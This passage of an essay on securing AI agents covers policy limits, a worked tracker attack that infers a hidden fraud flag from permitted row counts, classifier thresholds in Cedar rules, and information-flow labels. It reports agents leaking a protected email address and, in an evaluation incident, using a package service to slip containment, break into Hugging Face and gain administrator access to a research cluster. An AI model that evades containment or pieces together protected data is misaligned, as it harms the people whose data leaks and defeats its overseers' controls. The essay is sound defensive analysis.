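Several harmless answers can also combine to reveal private information. In Millstone and colleagues' benchmark, the full set of safeguards removed protected values from tool responses before the agent saw them. The agent's answer still contained a protected email address in 4 of 1,065 trials. The agent had worked out the address from the person's visible name and the organization's usual address format. In some cases, it included the address while explaining why it wouldn't disclose it.

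In another trial, an agent filtered records by a hidden field and reported how many rows matched. It revealed parts of the hidden value by narrowing the filter, although the value never appeared in any response. One of the two language model judges counted this as disclosing a protected fact, while the other judged that the agent had revealed only that such data existed. The automatic log check recorded no failure.

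Millstone and colleagues compare the row counts to a problem that Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz described in 1979. A statistical database answers questions about groups and hides facts about individuals. A common protection was to refuse any count covering too few people or nearly everyone. Denning and her coauthors showed that an attacker could get around this by combining the forbidden question with a "tracker", a group of permitted size.

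Suppose the retailer has 1,000 customers and lets a reporting agent count them with any filter, but refuses results below 5 or above 995. Someone wants to know whether the retailer has flagged customer-8841 for fraud. A direct count would be 0 or 1, so the tool refuses it. The attacker uses customers in the western region as the tracker:

```
western                                       400
not western                                   600
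western      or (customer-8841 and flagged)   401
not western  or (customer-8841 and flagged)   600

401 + 600 - (400 + 600) = 1
```

The two longer filters together cover every customer once, and customer-8841 a second time if the flag is set. The difference is 1, so the retailer has flagged this customer. Every count was accurate and within the limits. A policy analyzer that considers one request at a time could prove that the limits hold and would find nothing wrong.

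Removing a value from a response is therefore a weaker protection than proving that the response doesn't depend on it. The stronger property is called noninterference:

```
absence:          the hidden value does not appear in the response

noninterference:  if two databases differ only in hidden values,
                  the same queries get the same responses from both
```

An observer can check absence by reading one response. Noninterference requires the response to be the same in any two runs that differ only in the hidden value. The fraud count satisfies absence but fails noninterference, because the third count would have been 400 without the flag.

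Millstone and colleagues use the same distinction to explain the reconstructed email addresses, but it doesn't quite fit them. An agent that guesses an address from a name would make the same guess if the real address were different, so its answer doesn't depend on the hidden value. Even a system proven to satisfy noninterference would permit the guess. To prevent it, the organization would have to hide the names as well, or accept that an address anyone can guess is hardly secret.

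The row counts have better remedies. Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding the counts, requiring a minimum group size, and limiting the number of queries, though they tested none of these. The tracker shows that a minimum group size isn't enough by itself. The tool could also refuse filters on hidden fields, but policies may need such filters, for instance to restrict a team to its own records, so the tool would have to distinguish the filters a policy adds from those the agent chooses.

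### Classifiers inside a policy

If no ordinary attribute describes the content of an email, a classifier can try to produce one. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced this feature for AWS's agent gateway in June. The classifiers cover harmful content, prompt attacks and sensitive information. A rule for the retailer's email tool might look like this:

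```
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"SendEmail",
        resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retail-gateway")
when guardrails {
  BedrockGuardrails::ContentFilter(["HATE"], [context.input.body])
    ["HATE"].confidenceScore.greaterThan(decimal("0.2"))
};
```

When the agent tries to send an email, the gateway passes the body to the classifier, which returns a score from 0 to 1. The engine denies the call if the score is above the threshold of 0.2. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* explains that the classifier only reports a score, and that the customer chooses the threshold and what to do when a score exceeds it.

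In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) tested the feature with threats of violence. On one target, the gateway blocked the same Japanese sentence in three of four attempts, probably because its score fluctuated around the threshold. In another test, a rule that covered two services couldn't read the text sent to one of them, and the gateway denied every request to that service, including a harmless one. Denying the requests is safer than skipping the `forbid` rule, as Cedar does when one fails with an error, but it made the service unusable until Jinno split the rule in two.

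Plain Cedar can't express a guardrail condition, but the team can analyze these policies the same way as those with temporal conditions, by replacing the classifier's score with an unknown value. The solver can then prove that no email with a score above 0.2 goes out. The managers want to know that no hateful email goes out, but the classifier can give a hateful email a low score, and no proof about the policies reduces its error rate.

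A threshold trades one kind of error for another, as AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains. If it is too low, the rule blocks legitimate emails, and if it is too high, harmful ones get through. Recall is the share of harmful emails that the rule catches, and precision is the share of blocked emails that are really harmful. Suppose the agent writes 10,000 emails, of which 20 are hateful, and the classifier catches 18 of those but also flags 1% of the rest:

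```
caught:            18 of 20       recall 90%
wrongly blocked:   about 100
precision:         18 / 118       about 15%
```

Two hateful emails still go out, and most of the blocked ones are fine. AWS advises customers to log scores on real traffic for days or weeks before choosing a threshold. Those logs give a fair estimate of how a threshold will handle ordinary emails, but are much less useful against an attacker, who can reword a message until its score drops.

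A classifier can detect some harms more easily than others. In AWS's example, a bank rejects dispute descriptions that contain a Social Security number, which a classifier can find in the text. The email about the delivery driver may be polite, and a classifier can't determine from the text whether the accusation is true.

A team that uses classifiers should put them in `forbid` rules where it can. The proof of the $500 cap then holds whatever score the classifier returns. If the team instead writes a `permit` for refunds with a low fraud score, any error in the score can lead to a wrongful refund, and only the remaining limits restrict the loss.

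AWS can also run a classifier on a tool's output and withhold the output from the agent. The tool has already run by then, so this can protect data in a response but can't reverse a refund.

### Human approval and information-flow tracking

A person can consider facts that no attribute records. A manager who reads the complaint about the driver can ask what evidence there is, and a clerk can ask for a photo of the broken grinder. But this depends on what the approval screen shows and how much time the person has. If the screen shows only the customer, the order and the amount, the manager has the same information as the policy engine and can't tell the fraudster from the honest customer. Because approvers get tired, Millstone and colleagues recommend reviewing the policy when the number of approvals rises. Approval is most useful for calls that are rare and expensive, unlike a $40 refund.

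The company could also rely on the model's own judgment for whatever the policies miss. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tested this with 2,787 families of tasks, each with variants that check whether an agent both completes authorized work and stops harmful changes. No system it tested reliably did both when the harm was covert. An add-on that adjusts the model's reasoning improved authorized completion in all ten configurations, and in eight of them the agent still blocked covert harm at least as well as before. Models can evidently get better at this, but their judgment can't yet replace the missing attributes.

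Information-flow tracking addresses the cases where the harm lies in what happens to data after a permitted read. The system labels each piece of data and checks the labels at later calls. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of label. A confidentiality label records how secret the data is, so that secrets don't reach people who shouldn't have them. An integrity label records how trustworthy the data is, so that untrusted text doesn't influence important actions. A system called FIDES keeps one label of each kind for everything the model has read so far. For the retailer's agent, this might work as follows:

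```
start                         (public,       trusted)
read the order record         (confidential, trusted)
read the customer's note      (confidential, untrusted)

email an outside company      requires public data     → block
ProcessRefund                 requires trusted data    → block
```

Each time the model reads something, the system compares the old and new labels and keeps the higher secrecy level and the lower trust level. The label doesn't depend on what the note contains because, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains, unsafe behavior can come from the influence of untrusted data as well as from dangerous content. A note with no suspicious words can therefore still affect a refund.

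This would have stopped the theft of keys through `ping` if the system had labeled the keys as secret and treated `ping` as an outside destination. It could also close the row-count channel if each count inherits the label of the field the query filters on.

The example also shows the main drawback, which is that the agent can't do its job of issuing refunds after it reads one note from a customer. A language model mixes everything it reads, so the system has to assume that each output depends on every input. The labels soon become too strict to be useful, a problem that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label explosion. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a partial solution, in which the model that plans the calls never reads untrusted data. A second model reads the customer's note instead, so the note can't change which tools the planner calls.

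Eventually, though, the agent needs an exception. A refund has to depend on the customer's complaint, and the delivery company has to receive the customer's address. Information-flow systems allow this through rules that release selected secrets or treat selected data as trusted. Somebody has to decide which releases are acceptable, and that requires the same judgment about harm that the access policy couldn't express. Labels also don't help with the grinder case, because the customer is entitled to make a claim about their own order. Nor do they help when the agent guesses an email address from public facts.

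### A limit that needs no definition of harm

Defenders of authorization can accept all of this and still have a good argument, which is that a policy doesn't need to identify the harmful calls if the worst call it allows is tolerable. The team then replaces the harm premise with the weaker premise that no call satisfying C causes a loss greater than some amount.

Refunds are the ideal case. Suppose the policies permit a refund only to the customer who placed the order, only for orders without an earlier refund, and only for a positive amount that is below $500 and no more than the order's price. The money goes back to the card that paid. A customer has three orders, for $450, $200 and $40, and an attacker controls every word the model writes. The worst outcome for this account is:

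```
$450 + $200 + $40 = $690
```

The limit depends on the refund service recording each refund before it accepts the next, and on the order database being correct. If both conditions are met, the limit holds whether the customer lied, the model made a mistake or someone planted a note. The weaker premise is easy to defend because the tool only pays out `refundAmount`, so the direct loss can't exceed that amount. Nobody had to define fraud or predict what the model would do. The managers can decide whether to accept a possible loss of $690, as an insurer would.

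*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that companies can tighten such limits without losing earlier protection, as long as the meaning of the policies and their enforcement stay the same. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, because a model that improves on one attack may get worse on another.

The same reasoning gives almost nothing when a call's effects don't depend on the attributes that the policy restricts. Suppose a company lets its agents connect only to an internal service that supplies software packages. In Cedar, the rule might be:

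```
permit (principal, action == Action::"connect",
        resource == Host::"package-registry");
```

If this is the only `permit`, a solver can prove that the agents are not permitted to connect to any other computer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident at OpenAI in which agents had a similar restriction during an evaluation, with some of the model's own safeguards disabled. But the package service they were allowed to connect to could itself make requests to the internet, so the rule in effect permitted internet access. The agents used the service to reach outside computers and to communicate between runs that were supposed to be isolated. They broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, without any attacker directing them.

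The position paper attributes the incident to incomplete enforcement and argues that it doesn't show that containment is hopeless. That seems fair, since the same rule would have been much more valuable if the package service could fetch only approved packages. But that improvement would have come from changing the service, while the policy and its proof stayed the same.

AWS describes policies as a "safety envelope" within which an agent can operate freely. This is mostly accurate for refunds, but for a free-text email the policy limits who receives the message and leaves its content almost entirely unrestricted. AWS acknowledges this kind of limit in its advice on writing policies, where it assigns the duty to act in the customer's best financial interest to the agent's instructions, evaluations and training.

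Companies can often narrow what an agent is able to do by redesigning its tools. An agent that looks up orders through `GetOrder`, with an order number as its only argument, has far fewer ways to do damage than one that can send arbitrary commands to the database. But narrower tools are also less flexible. A customer-service agent may never need the general tool, but a coding agent can't do much of its work without a shell.
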